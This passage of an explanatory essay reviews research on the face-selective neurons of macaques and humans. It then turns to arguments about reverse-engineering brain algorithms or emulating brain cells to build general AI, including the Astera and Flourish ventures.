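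Some of the cells' selectivity comes from a crude pattern of light and dark. Tsao's group made artificial faces out of 11 regions, varied the brightness of each region, and compared all 55 pairs. Almost 100 cells in the middle patches fired more when the left eye was darker than the nose, and none fired more for the reverse. On a real face, the eye stays darker than the nose when the lighting changes, whereas the upper lip can be lighter or darker than the cheek. A cell that responds to reliable contrasts can help detect a face, whoever it belongs to. Contrast can't be the whole explanation, because people also see faces in line drawings, and other experiments found cells that responded to particular parts, such as hair or irises.

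### Tolerance of viewpoint

A left profile and a frontal view of the same person have less in common, pixel by pixel, than frontal views of two different people. In *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, Freiwald and Tsao (2010) studied how the patches respond to the same person seen from different angles. They showed monkeys 200 pictures of 25 people, each in eight head positions, and recorded from two middle patches (ML and MF) and two patches further forward (AL and AM).

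| Patch | Head positions that excite a typical cell | Share of cells sensitive to whose face it is | Average delay before response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML and MF | One view, or a few similar ones | 19% | 88 ms |
| AL | A view and its mirror image | 45% | 104 ms |
| AM | Almost any, except the back of the head | 73% | 124 ms |

The mirror symmetry in AL surprised Freiwald and Tsao. Of 215 cells there, 92 responded at least twice as strongly to one full profile as to frontal faces. On average, these cells responded to the opposite profile 92% as strongly as to the first. In ML and MF, cells that responded to profiles responded to only one side.

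Freiwald and Tsao proposed a wiring scheme that applies Hubel and Wiesel's idea of pooling to different views of the head. In their scheme, cells that respond to a person's left profile and cells that respond to the same person's right profile excite the same cell in AL. Several AL cells that together cover all the views of that person then excite a cell in AM. Inhibition between cells for different people keeps the responses selective. In a simulation, this scheme reproduced the main patterns in the data, and the delays in the table fit a relay from the middle patches through AL to AM. But nobody has traced the connections cell by cell. The tolerance in AL and AM also built up during each response, which suggests that signals circulate within or between patches instead of passing through once.

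The monkeys had never met any of the 25 people, so AM cells tolerate changes of viewpoint even for new faces. Any learning this requires must have happened earlier, with other faces.

### A face as fifty numbers

Tsao's group had already found a clue to the code in experiments with cartoon faces. The cartoons varied in 19 ways, such as the distance between the eyes, and a typical cell in the middle patches responded to a few of these features. Its firing rose steadily from one extreme of a feature to the other, so it might fire most for the widest-set eyes and least for the closest-set.

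Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, extended this to realistic faces. They started with photographs of 200 people facing the camera and marked 58 landmarks on each by hand, such as points along the outlines of the eyes and mouth. The positions of these landmarks describe the face's shape. A program then warped each photograph to move its landmarks to the average positions across all the faces. The warped photographs describe each face's appearance, including the colouring of the skin and eyes, separately from its shape.

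Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, reduced each description to 25 numbers. The two sets of 25 numbers together make any such face a point in a 50-dimensional space, with the average face at the centre. Most dimensions affect several parts of the face at once. The main shape dimension, for example, changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes.

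Chang and Tsao drew 2,000 new faces at random from this space and showed each one to two monkeys for 150 milliseconds at a time, three to five times per cell. They recorded from 205 cells, 106 in the middle patches and 99 in AM. For each cell, they averaged the faces according to how strongly each had made it fire. The line from the average face to this result is the cell's axis. Their model of the cell's firing rate r is:

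r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₅₀f₅₀ + c₀

The values f₁ to f₅₀ are the face's 50 numbers. The weights c₁ to c₅₀ give the direction of the cell's axis and how steeply its firing changes along it, and c₀ is the cell's response to the average face. The cell projects the face onto its axis, so its firing depends only on how far along the axis the face lies. On average, a cell was significantly sensitive to about six of the 50 dimensions. Cells in the middle patches depended more on shape, and cells in AM more on appearance.

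### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that only two numbers describe a face, x for how wide it is and y for how dark its eyes are, in arbitrary units. Two cells follow the axis model:

- Cell 1 fires at 20 + 4x + 3y spikes per second
- Cell 2 fires at 20 + x − 2y spikes per second.

A third, imaginary cell follows the rival "exemplar" model, in which each cell responds most to one particular face and less to faces that differ more from it. This cell fires 30 spikes per second in response to face A, and 4 fewer for each unit of distance between A and the face shown.

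| Face | x | y | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Exemplar cell for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 30 | 17 | 30 |
| B | 4 | −2 | 30 | 28 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 38 | 19 | 22 |

B is much wider than A and has paler eyes, but cell 1 fires at 30 for both. Going from A to B adds 3 to x, which raises the rate by 12, and subtracts 4 from y, which lowers it by 12. The step from A to B is at right angles to the cell's axis, and any step in that direction, however long, leaves the cell's firing rate unchanged. The exemplar cell, however, responds much less to B than to A.

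Cell 1's rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish A from B, but cell 2's does. Anyone who knows the formulas can work out the face from the two rates. Rates of 30 and 17 mean that 4x + 3y = 10 and x − 2y = −3, and the only solution is x = 1 and y = 2, which is face A. The same two cells could identify any other face in this space, including an unfamiliar one. With 50 dimensions there are 50 unknowns, so a decoder needs at least 50 cells, and more in practice because firing is noisy.

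### How well the formula holds up

Chang and Tsao tested the right-angle prediction directly. While still recording from a cell, they computed its axis, generated faces that varied along it and at right angles to it, and showed the monkey these faces. In 22 cells, the response varied on average 8.5% as much at right angles to the axis as along it.

They also fitted both models to the responses of 32 cells to 1,900 faces and used them to predict the responses to 100 others. The axis model, with an added curve to allow for responses that don't rise in a straight line, explained 57% of the variation, and the exemplar model explained 42%. Noise limited any model to about 71%, so the axis model captured about four fifths of the explainable variation.

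To reconstruct the faces, they fitted a decoder to the responses of all 205 cells to 1,999 of the 2,000 faces, then used it to estimate the 50 numbers describing the remaining face. They repeated this for each face. Pictures generated from these numbers look very much like the originals. The decoder identified the right face from a set of 40 about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance.

The reconstructions are less like mind-reading than they look, because the decoder combined cells that Chang and Tsao had recorded one after another in two monkeys, and the monkeys saw only faces that the 50 numbers could describe. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary of the same title, object that the study never established what result would count as failure. They ask whether face cells would behave any differently if someone built a similar space from pictures of round fruit. This is a fair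 criticism of the decoding, but less so of the test at right angles, which the cells could easily have failed.

For anyone who wants to port the algorithm, the bigger gap is how to get from a picture to the 50 numbers. Chang and Tsao computed these numbers from landmarks marked by hand, whereas the brain has to derive something like them from light on the retina. Chang and Tsao suspect that it does so in a series of stages like those of an artificial neural network, but their formula describes only what happens after those stages. In Marr's terms, they found a representation and the last and simplest step of the algorithm, most of which is still unknown.

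They suggest several reasons why a brain might use axes. In their simulations, a small number of axis cells identified faces better than the same number of exemplar cells and were less affected by noise, as long as the space had more than three dimensions. The same cells can also be used for other tasks, such as judging whether a face is male or female. Similarly, a colour screen mixes red, green and blue instead of having a separate lamp for every shade.

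### Cells for particular people

Neuroscientists call a neuron that responds to only one person a grandmother cell. The name comes from a made-up story that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT in the late 1960s, in which a surgeon removes all the cells for "mother" from the brain of Philip Roth's character Portnoy. Portnoy can then no longer remember his mother, though he still remembers the blintzes she cooked. The alternative is a population code, in which many cells each respond to many faces and the pattern across all of them identifies the person.

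Face cells in the visual cortex use a population code. Gross pointed out in 2002 that even the most selective face cells usually respond, if more weakly, to several people. Some AM cells looked like exceptions because in the 2010 experiment they fired for only about two of the 25 people, in almost any view. Chang and Tsao found that such cells also measured position along an axis, but fired only near one end of it. The few faces that excited a cell often looked nothing like one another, because they differed in directions perpendicular to the axis, and the experimenters could generate many more faces that excited it equally well. Rossion and Taubert call the grandmother cell a straw man that researchers in this field never took seriously, although the idea has long persisted outside the field.

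Cells much closer to the popular idea exist in the medial temporal lobe, a region beyond the visual cortex that includes the hippocampus, which is essential for forming lasting memories. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from cells there in eight patients with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. Each patient first looked at about 90 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The team then showed three to eight different versions of each picture that had made at least one cell respond.

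One cell in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and for almost none of the other 80 pictures. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her written name. A photograph and a written name share no visual features, so the cell must have been responding to something more like the idea of the person.

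Such cells were a small minority. The electrodes picked up 993 units, each a single cell or a few cells whose signals could not be separated. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing, which for 38 of them was a person. Only eight responded to both a person and that person's name.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues do not think that they found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. A session also lasted only about half an hour and covered a tiny fraction of what the patient could recognise. If each cell responded to only one thing in the world, the chance of finding that thing among 90 pictures would be very small, so a cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston probably also responds to things the patient was not shown.

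These cells probably don't carry out recognition either. They begin to fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, long after cells in IT do, and people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can usually still perceive pictures normally. Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggest that the cells help turn what a person sees into memories.

An area that specialises in familiar faces may link the face patches to the medial temporal lobe. Landi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *A fast link between face perception and memory in the temporal pole*, recorded from a small area near the front tip of the temporal lobe in macaques. Cells there responded to the faces of individuals that the monkeys knew personally. Shugart, in *Next Time You Spot That Familiar Face, Thank Your Temporal Pole*, notes that the study distinguished these faces from ones the monkeys had seen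 only on a screen. According to Rockefeller University's *Scientists discover a new class of neurons for remembering faces*, Freiwald called the region a "grandmother face area" because the cells seemed to work as a group. Deen, Husain and Freiwald (2024), in *A familiar face and person processing area in the human temporal pole*, describe a possible human counterpart.

Tsao's laboratory disputes the finding in monkeys. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) reanalyzes the data that Landi and colleagues published. A few very active cells had dominated the average, and when each cell counted equally, the area no longer appeared specific to familiar faces. The paper reports that familiarity instead changes the cells' axes, late in the response. If so, a memory of a face might partly consist of a change in the code that ordinary face cells use, without requiring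 a separate set of cells.

### Stimulating and silencing face cells

A decoder can find information in cells even if the brain never uses those cells for that purpose. To support this point, Rossion and Taubert cite a 1992 experiment by Charles Heywood and Alan Cowey, who destroyed the superior temporal sulcus, where experimenters usually find face cells, on both sides of monkeys' brains. They reported that the damage had only a small effect on the monkeys' ability to recognise individual faces but made them much worse at judging which way a face was looking. Rossion and Taubert conclude that many of these cells may read gaze rather than identity, and that people may have evolved a separate system for identity. However, the surgery came before anyone had mapped the face patches, so it is hard to know how much of each patch was lost.

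Electrical stimulation gives stronger evidence that the patches matter for perceiving faces. In 2006 Arash Afraz and colleagues trained monkeys to judge whether a very noisy picture showed a face. A weak current at a face-selective site made them more likely to choose "face", and the effect was larger at more selective sites. In 2017 Sebastian Moeller, Tsao and colleagues had monkeys judge whether two pictures were the same, and found that stimulating a face patch strongly distorted their perception of faces. It did not change how they perceived many other objects, but it did affect some with a vaguely face-like shape, including apples. Shi and colleagues cite these distortions as evidence that the patches have a special role in representing faces.

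Similar evidence comes from people. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated a face-selective part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, in a patient awaiting epilepsy surgery. The patient said the doctor's face had turned into someone else's, while everything else looked the same. Damage can have lasting effects, and *Theta synchronization coordinates ventral temporal and medial temporal coding of human face familiarity* links failures to recognise familiar faces to injuries in the ventral or medial temporal lobe.

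Stimulation proves that unusual activity in a patch can disturb perception, but silencing cells is a better test of whether perception normally depends on that patch. In 2015 Afraz, Edward Boyden and James DiCarlo used light to silence patches of IT about a millimetre across while monkeys judged whether faces were male or female. The monkeys made slightly more mistakes when the silenced cells were face-selective. One would expect a small effect if the code is spread across several patches on both sides of the brain.

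### A code for faces or a code for objects

The brain may process faces differently from other objects. People are much better at telling noses or mouths apart when they see them in a whole, upright face. Some researchers think this is because the brain first decides whether something is a face and, only if it is one, analyses it with machinery reserved for faces. If they are right, the axis code might reveal little about how the brain recognises a chair, let alone about the rest of the cortex.

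In 2020 Pinglei Bao, Tsao and colleagues argued for a more general code. They showed pictures of many kinds of objects to AlexNet, an artificial network trained to label photographs, and used the activity in one of its late layers to place each object in an "object space". The two main dimensions of this space separate spiky objects from stubby ones, and animate-looking objects from inanimate ones. Cells across much of IT responded as if to an object's position along a particular axis of this space, and cells with similar axes lay close together. On this account, the face patches are the region for stubby, animate-looking objects.

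Kasper Vinken, Livingstone and colleagues strengthened the case in 2023 when they found that the responses of cells in and around face patches to hundreds of non-face objects predicted how selective the cells were for faces. Networks trained to classify objects in general captured this relationship, but simple properties of colour and shape did not. If face cells detected only eyes, noses and mouths, their responses to other objects should have been much less predictive. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* suggests that something similar holds as early as V4, where many cells' responses vary gradually along an axis between the pictures that excite them most and least.

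Shi and colleagues tested the two views against each other. The senior member of the team is Tsao, whom the Astera Institute hired in December 2025 to lead a neuroscience programme. The team showed each of three macaques between 1,050 and 2,000 human faces and 1,392 other objects, then calculated each cell's axis twice, once from its responses to faces and once from its responses to objects. If there is a single general code, the two axes should agree. But when the team averaged the responses over 50 to 220 milliseconds, the axes were essentially unrelated. The object axes nearly all pointed towards the part of object space where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many directions.

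Analyzing the responses in 20-millisecond windows showed why. From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's face axis roughly matched its object axis. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the code changed across the whole population. In 62% of cells in the middle patch, the face axis reversed direction in the two main dimensions of object space, so the faces that had excited the cell most now excited it least. Cells also became sensitive to finer differences between faces. The axis for other objects stayed the same.

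The reversal makes sense if the cells first help detect a face and then help identify it. To detect a face, a cell should respond to what faces share and other objects lack. These shared features don't help tell faces apart, so subtracting them after detection leaves more of the cell's range for the differences. Decoding supports this account. Using many cells, Shi and colleagues could identify faces better from the later activity than from the earlier, though with few cells the earlier activity worked better. A decoder fitted to one period failed completely on the other, so the change is more than a gradual sharpening.

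The switch doesn't seem to be a side effect of strong firing. Pictures of animal bodies without faces excited the cells more than some faces did but never set it off, while some degraded faces set it off even though the cells responded weakly. The switch happened later in AM than in the middle patch, so feedback from AM can't be the cause. A simple model in which neighbouring cells inhibit one another produced the same reversal, although that doesn't prove the brain does it this way.

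Shi and colleagues say this resolves the dispute, because the code is general at first and specific to faces afterwards. That seems right for the face patches, but faces may not be unique. In the team's other recordings, many cells outside the patches also changed axes when the monkey saw the kind of object that excited them most, though more weakly and less consistently. Perhaps much of IT detects a broad category and then switches to a code suited to members of that category, with faces as the clearest case.

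The switch also weakens the one-way account of recognition for easy pictures, such as a clear face on a plain background, where that account seemed strongest. The first wave of activity is enough to establish that the picture shows a face, but identifying whose face it is relies partly on a second code that appears a few hundredths of a second later. The formula from 2017 averages each response over 50 to 300 milliseconds, so it blends the two codes. A program that copied face cells more closely would need weights that change partway through the response, and a rule for when to change them.

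## The case for finding the brain's algorithms and writing them as code

Supporters of algorithm-level emulation want a program that does a neural circuit's job, and they expect that job to be much simpler than the cells that do it. They would not make the program switch codes partway through looking at a face just because face cells do. The argument started with the retina, because engineers already had programs that did something similar to what its neurons do.

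### From the retina to the rest of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs in a comment for the website Edge. About ten times a second, dozens of neurons at each of the retina's roughly one million effective pixels detect whether a boundary is visible there. An efficient vision program needs more than 100 calculations to do a similar task. Moravec conceded that most of the brain was still a mystery, but thought that its other neurons did about as much computation as the visual ones. On that assumption, a computer doing 100 trillion calculations per second would match the whole brain.

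The estimate also assumes that programmers replace each group of a few hundred neurons with code that runs a few hundred thousand calculations per second. Modelling each neuron separately would take more computing, perhaps a lot more, because it rules out shortcuts that work only on a whole group. But Moravec also saw an advantage in modelling neurons separately, since nobody would have to find an efficient algorithm for each group. With good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, the remaining work would be merely laborious.

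Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, based a forecast partly on Moravec's figure. He expected that once researchers could wire up idealised neurons the way the brain does, they could also replace modules of 1,000 neurons with something that needed less computation. He thought they might know enough about the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, to do this between 2004 and 2008. They did not, and in 2012 DiCarlo and colleagues still described even the algorithm for recognising objects as little understood. Bostrom also noted that if researchers can design these replacements only after building a whole brain, the reduction in computation comes too late to help them build it.

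Bostrom thought a machine could learn adult skills as a child does, so no one would have to write them out by hand. It would need the right learning rules, plenty of sensory input and a suitable starting structure. Cameras and microphones could supply the input. The brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and Bostrom thought neuroscientists were not far from knowing them. The starting structure worried him more, because if evolution had given every mental function its own intricate inborn wiring, researchers would have to decipher each one separately. He thought this unlikely, partly because of work by Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski on how the brain develops.

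Backpropagation trains an artificial network by working backwards from its errors to adjust each connection. Engineers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of connections, though Bostrom wrote in 1998 that it worked well only up to a few thousand neurons. AI therefore needs the brain's own learning rules less than it seemed to then, but those rules might still be better in some ways, such as learning from fewer examples.

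In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom proposed that researchers work out how the brain does things and "copy nature's solution". As evidence that this could work, he noted that they already had reasonably good models of the primary visual cortex (V1) and were working their way up to later stages of visual processing. Elsewhere, he said that imitating biology was more certain to succeed eventually, because researchers can take apart, piece by piece, the one system they know to be capable of general intelligence. He added that a less natural approach might well succeed sooner.

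### Kurzweil against Allen and Greaves

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that researchers would reverse engineer the brain one region at a time and have models of the whole brain by the end of the 2020s. He expected better brain scanners to let them model each region, check the model against the real region's behaviour, and use the methods they discovered in AI. His examples included Lloyd Watts's model of a series of regions that process sound, and a simulation of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement.

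In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil proposed that the neocortex consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers of roughly 100 neurons each, arranged in a hierarchy and all working in much the same way. If the cortex is that uniform, there would be fewer algorithms to find, because understanding one recogniser would explain much about the rest.

In October 2011, between the two books, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who also founded an institute for brain science, and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil's forecast. They argued that AI would not reach human level by 2045. According to the AI Impacts summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, their argument starts from the premise that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from inventing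 something equivalent from scratch.

Allen and Greaves thought that a "complexity brake" would slow the first of these. They wrote that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study kept revealing more variation (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). In a longer extract, quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they argued that deeper study of any natural system requires more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories. They considered the brain especially hard to study because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular task, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors.

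Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, based his main argument against Allen's complexity brake on the size of the human genome. The genome has about 3.2 billion letters of four kinds, so at two bits per letter it holds some 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, half of them relevant to the brain. Specifying the brain's connections one by one would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, so the genome must instead describe patterns that the brain repeats many times.

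Allen and Greaves were right about research into mechanisms. In the face patches, researchers found cells that respond to faces, then a formula for the cells' responses, then a switch between two codes within a single response. Each advance raised a harder question. But this counts against porting only if a programmer needs to know the whole mechanism. It also doesn't show that inventing something from scratch would fail, and most of the progress in AI since 2011 has come from doing that.

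Kurzweil's calculation rules out the possibility that evolution designed every circuit in the brain individually. It puts a limit on how much inborn design there is to discover, but that design may still be hard to find. The genome is a set of instructions for growing a brain, and nobody can tell from it how the finished brain computes. Experience then adds much more information, which a programmer would have to supply some other way, presumably by having the program learn.

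### Complicated mechanisms with simple jobs

Steven Byrnes (2020) answers the complexity brake better in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, because he accepts most of Allen and Greaves's claims. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) Byrnes thinks neuroscientists may never fully explain how even a worm's neurons work, but that this hardly matters for AI.

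Byrnes uses an electronic circuit to show how opaque a working mechanism can be. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used random variation and selection to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit worked with just 37 logic gates, which looked like too few. It relied on electrical side effects, used some transistors as something other than on-off switches, and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Neurons have many more physical properties than logic gates, so evolution has had more side effects to use.

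Byrnes also points to very short computer programs that nobody could prove would either stop or run forever. When he wrote, these included some programs with only five internal states, though an online collaboration settled those cases in 2024. The example also weakens Kurzweil's reply to Allen. If mathematicians needed decades to understand programs that fit on one line, a genome of 50 million bytes could easily build something that nobody can understand.

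His main example from biology is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of lobsters and crabs. Byrnes quotes *The Idea of the Brain*, Matthew Cobb's history of neuroscience, on how little a wiring diagram has helped. Neuroscientists have the complete diagram of this circuit, and after decades of recording and computer modelling they still can't fully explain how it works. The same neuron can even behave quite differently in two animals. But the circuit's output is a rhythm, and Byrnes remarks that he can produce a rhythm in one line of the programming language Python. For example:

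`signal = math.sin(2 * math.pi * t)`

With t in seconds, the signal rises and falls once a second. The real circuit makes several groups of muscles contract in turn, and reproducing this would take a few copies of the line with different delays.

Byrnes argues more generally that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same. He reasons that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so those regularities must explain why the circuit is useful. The mechanism can be extremely convoluted, he says, but "the useful part of the input-output relation cannot be that complicated".

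He is most confident about the neocortex. He thinks it is a fairly uniform machine whose one overall task is to learn patterns in its inputs, outputs and rewards, build a model that predicts them, and use the model to choose outputs that bring more reward. Any trick that part of the neocortex uses must serve that task, perhaps by making predictions more accurate or searches more efficient. A researcher who knows the task therefore knows what kind of explanation to look for.

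Byrnes is much less confident about the brainstem and the hypothalamus, where he thinks evolved instincts are located. Suppose an instinctive reaction helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in another 499. Evolution could have kept it because it helped slightly more often than it hurt, but no one could give a tidy account of its purpose or write a short specification for a programmer to follow. In a later comment on the essay, he says that people's social instincts are probably hard to understand in this way. He doesn't think AGI requires them, but he thinks understanding them would help a lot in making AGI safe.

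This leads Byrnes to the odd conclusion that the key principles of human intelligence will be easier to find than those of a worm with 100 neurons. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool, so researchers know what their program has to do. A feature of a worm's neuron might be an accident, or it might help in an emergency that happens once in five generations, and telling which is very hard. Byrnes would agree that explaining a particular behaviour of the worm is feasible, but he thinks it is hopeless to try to list everything its nervous system does to help it survive and reproduce.

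He uses the same distinction to explain why many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. They mean explaining every calculation and how the cells carry it out, and he agrees that this would take centuries. He expects that a rough understanding of the neocortex could lead to AGI within perhaps a few decades, but he calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

The lobster example is unusually favourable to Byrnes, because describing a rhythm is almost the same as programming one. By contrast, engineers knew that the ventral stream is useful for recognising objects, but they still spent decades failing to write a program that could do it as well as people.

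Byrnes's claim is more plausible as a claim about learning. The code for a learning procedure can be short even if what it learns is far too complicated for anyone to write down, and the machine Byrnes describes is a learner. On this reading, the most valuable algorithm in the visual cortex is the one that adjusts the connections, which partly produces the edge detectors and face axes. Recordings from adult animals have revealed a good deal about these detectors and axes but much less about how the connections are adjusted. The success of vision research is therefore weaker evidence for his claim than it first appears.

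### Using the brain to narrow the search

James DiCarlo makes a more modest claim, which doesn't require working out an algorithm from biology alone. In *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*, a 2018 essay on the MIT School of Science website, he compares intelligence to a skyscraper whose floors are algorithms. Early AI researchers started with conscious reasoning, which occupies the floors above the street. Recognising a face or following one voice at a noisy party happens out of sight in the basement, which supports all the floors above.

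Many different algorithms could do the work of any one stage, so an engineer who knows only the goal would struggle to find the one the brain uses. DiCarlo proposes using measurements of the brain to narrow the search. Suppose that two programs label the same 90% of a set of photographs correctly. An engineer can't tell from their answers which is the better account of the brain. But if the responses of cells in V4 and IT to those photographs resemble the responses of the middle layers in only one of the programs, the engineer can discard the other and try variations on the one that matches.

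DiCarlo's evidence is the sudden improvement in computer vision in 2012. For decades, engineers had built vision programs that performed far worse than people, while neuroscientists had collected measurements without finding the algorithm. In his account, the breakthrough came when researchers combined the two approaches by building many-layered networks with brain-like responses and training them on tasks that people do well.

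The history supports a weaker version of this. AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 advance in image recognition, was convolutional, and its designers did not fit it to recordings from neurons. Researchers had taken a good general layout from the brain decades earlier, which is closer to loose inspiration than to reverse engineering. The essay also listed using language and creating mathematics among things no AI could do, and networks trained mainly on text now do both. Measurements of the brain may speed up the search for algorithms, but engineers have found a lot without them.

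*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) tests whether biological wiring gives a network any advantage on tasks unrelated to the animal it came from. It uses the connectome of a male fruit fly as the fixed wiring of an artificial network. Training can change the strength of each connection but cannot add new ones. The paper compares this network with shuffled versions that keep the number of connections into and out of each neuron the same.

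| Task | Real fly wiring | Shuffled wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers within a limited range, on sums not used in training | 92.8% | 67.9% |
| Matching scenes to descriptions, with a vocabulary of 100 words | 61.6% | 44.2% |

The language task was strict because the network also had to match a second version of each scene, with the order reversed, to its own description. Since the shuffled networks had the same number of connections, the fly's advantage must come from the larger pattern of its wiring. This is decent evidence for DiCarlo's idea that facts about brains can help engineers find better designs. However, shuffled wiring is a weak baseline, and the result doesn't show that the fly's wiring would beat a network engineers had designed for the purpose. Cho and colleagues also didn't have to identify any algorithm in the fly, so their method is closer to copying cells than to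 porting an algorithm.

### Astera and Flourish

The Astera Institute, which has run an AGI research programme called Obelisk, is one of two organisations now putting large sums into this approach. It promised more than $600 million over ten years when it hired Doris Tsao in December 2025. Tsao's team is betting that the brain's code is compositional, meaning it has basic units and rules for combining them, as language has words and grammar. They plan to record from large numbers of neurons across many kinds of sights and behaviours, and to work out the units and rules from the recordings. Then they will stimulate neurons in new combinations and check whether this produces the perceptions the rules predict.

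The last step makes this a much better test than decoding alone. Even complete success would give researchers only part of what they need for a port, because they would still have to find the steps the brain takes from one representation to the next.

Dileep George leads the AI side of the work. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, announced in February that George was coming from Google DeepMind and that Astera had committed over $1 billion to the effort over the next decade. It is unclear whether this includes the $600 million. George had earlier co-founded Vicarious, whose brain-inspired program could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, after training on relatively few examples. At Astera, his team will work on agents that keep learning as their surroundings change, on identifying which of many actions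 earned a rare reward, and on memory. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, also from DeepMind, will lead research on models of the world for long-range planning.

McCaleb, Astera's co-founder, gives two main reasons for the investment. He argues that current AI can't plan over long sequences of actions, learn continuously from experience or pick up a task from a few examples as people do. In his view, its developers also can't reliably explain its decisions or keep its goals in line with human values in new situations. He thinks companies have focused so heavily on enlarging one kind of network that they may be missing better designs.

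Long-range planning is a weaker reason to copy the brain's algorithms than it was in February, because AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The other gaps are more persistent. It isn't obvious that a brain-like system would be easier to interpret or align, since brains are hard to interpret.

*Neuro-AI*, Astera's description of the programme, lists research questions and proposes measuring progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI. Tsao's group recently found that face cells switch between codes, but this finding is not yet an AI method.

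Flourish is a company whose main aim is to save energy. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier led the creation of Internet Explorer, founded it in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Catalio Capital's *Our Team* also lists Joshua Vogelstein, who co-founded the Open Connectome Project, as a co-founder of Flourish. In June 2026 Wired reported that Flourish had raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with about a fifth of the money coming from Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). Wired described the project as a hunt for the brain's "core algorithm".

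Flourish's laboratory will use electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that many researchers think are important in processing information. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* explains that the company wants to turn what it learns into new software designs that run on ordinary chips. Most neurons in the brain are not directly connected to most others, and each one fires only when its input passes a threshold. A typical AI model does a much larger share of its calculations at every step, whether or not they matter for the answer.

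Flourish estimates that a graphics card in a data centre uses about 30 times as much power as a brain, or about 600 watts if a brain uses 20. It hopes to cut this by more than a factor of ten, which is roughly consistent with the target of 20 to 50 watts given in Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). But these figures compare one card with one brain, which don't do the same amount or kind of work.

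Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, and before that plans to offer a model that can keep learning on consumer devices. Tech Times noted that, as of early June 2026, the company had not shown a working system that matched its ambitions. Relying on wiring diagrams is also risky, because a complete diagram of the 30 neurons in the lobster's stomach circuit did not tell researchers how the circuit works. Byrnes would advise starting from what a column is useful for and treating the diagram as a source of clues. Starting from function is harder for a column than for a stomach, since neuroscientists don't agree on what columns do.

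## The case for copying cells instead of understanding them

A wiring diagram is more obviously useful for copying a circuit than for explaining it. The economist Robin Hanson thinks copying is the easier route to human-level AI. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* he compares whole brain emulation with "ordinary AI", his term for the other usual ways of writing intelligent software. Both routes require people to understand something well enough to build a working substitute for it. Ordinary AI needs a substitute for nearly everything useful a brain does, whereas emulation needs substitutes only for brain cells.

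### A model for each type of cell

In Hanson's account, a brain cell's job is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out. A model can leave out the machinery the cell uses to reproduce or fight infection. Emulation also requires a detailed scan and a large computer, but Hanson argues that the simpler the cells' job is, the less the scan has to show and the smaller the computer can be.

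A brain can't be simpler than its cells. Hanson bets that the best substitute for a brain won't be simpler than the best substitute for a cell either, though he grants that it could be if intelligence is basically simple and evolution produced it in an unnecessarily complicated way. People do a very wide range of tasks, and a system that does all of them may have to be complex even if a simple program can do each one. In the parts of the brain that researchers have been able to emulate, such as the first stages of sight and hearing, each cell's contribution looks fairly simple.

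Hanson gives a general reason to expect this in *Signal Mappers Decouple*. A signal processor is anything that maintains a particular relation between its inputs and its outputs. Every signal processor has vastly more physical details, such as the positions of its molecules, than signals. If those details affected the output much, the relation would break down, so a working design, whether engineered or evolved, has to prevent most of them from doing so. His evidence is that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head, or on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to signal, so an emulation that worked like a mildly drugged brain would be good enough for most of the economy.

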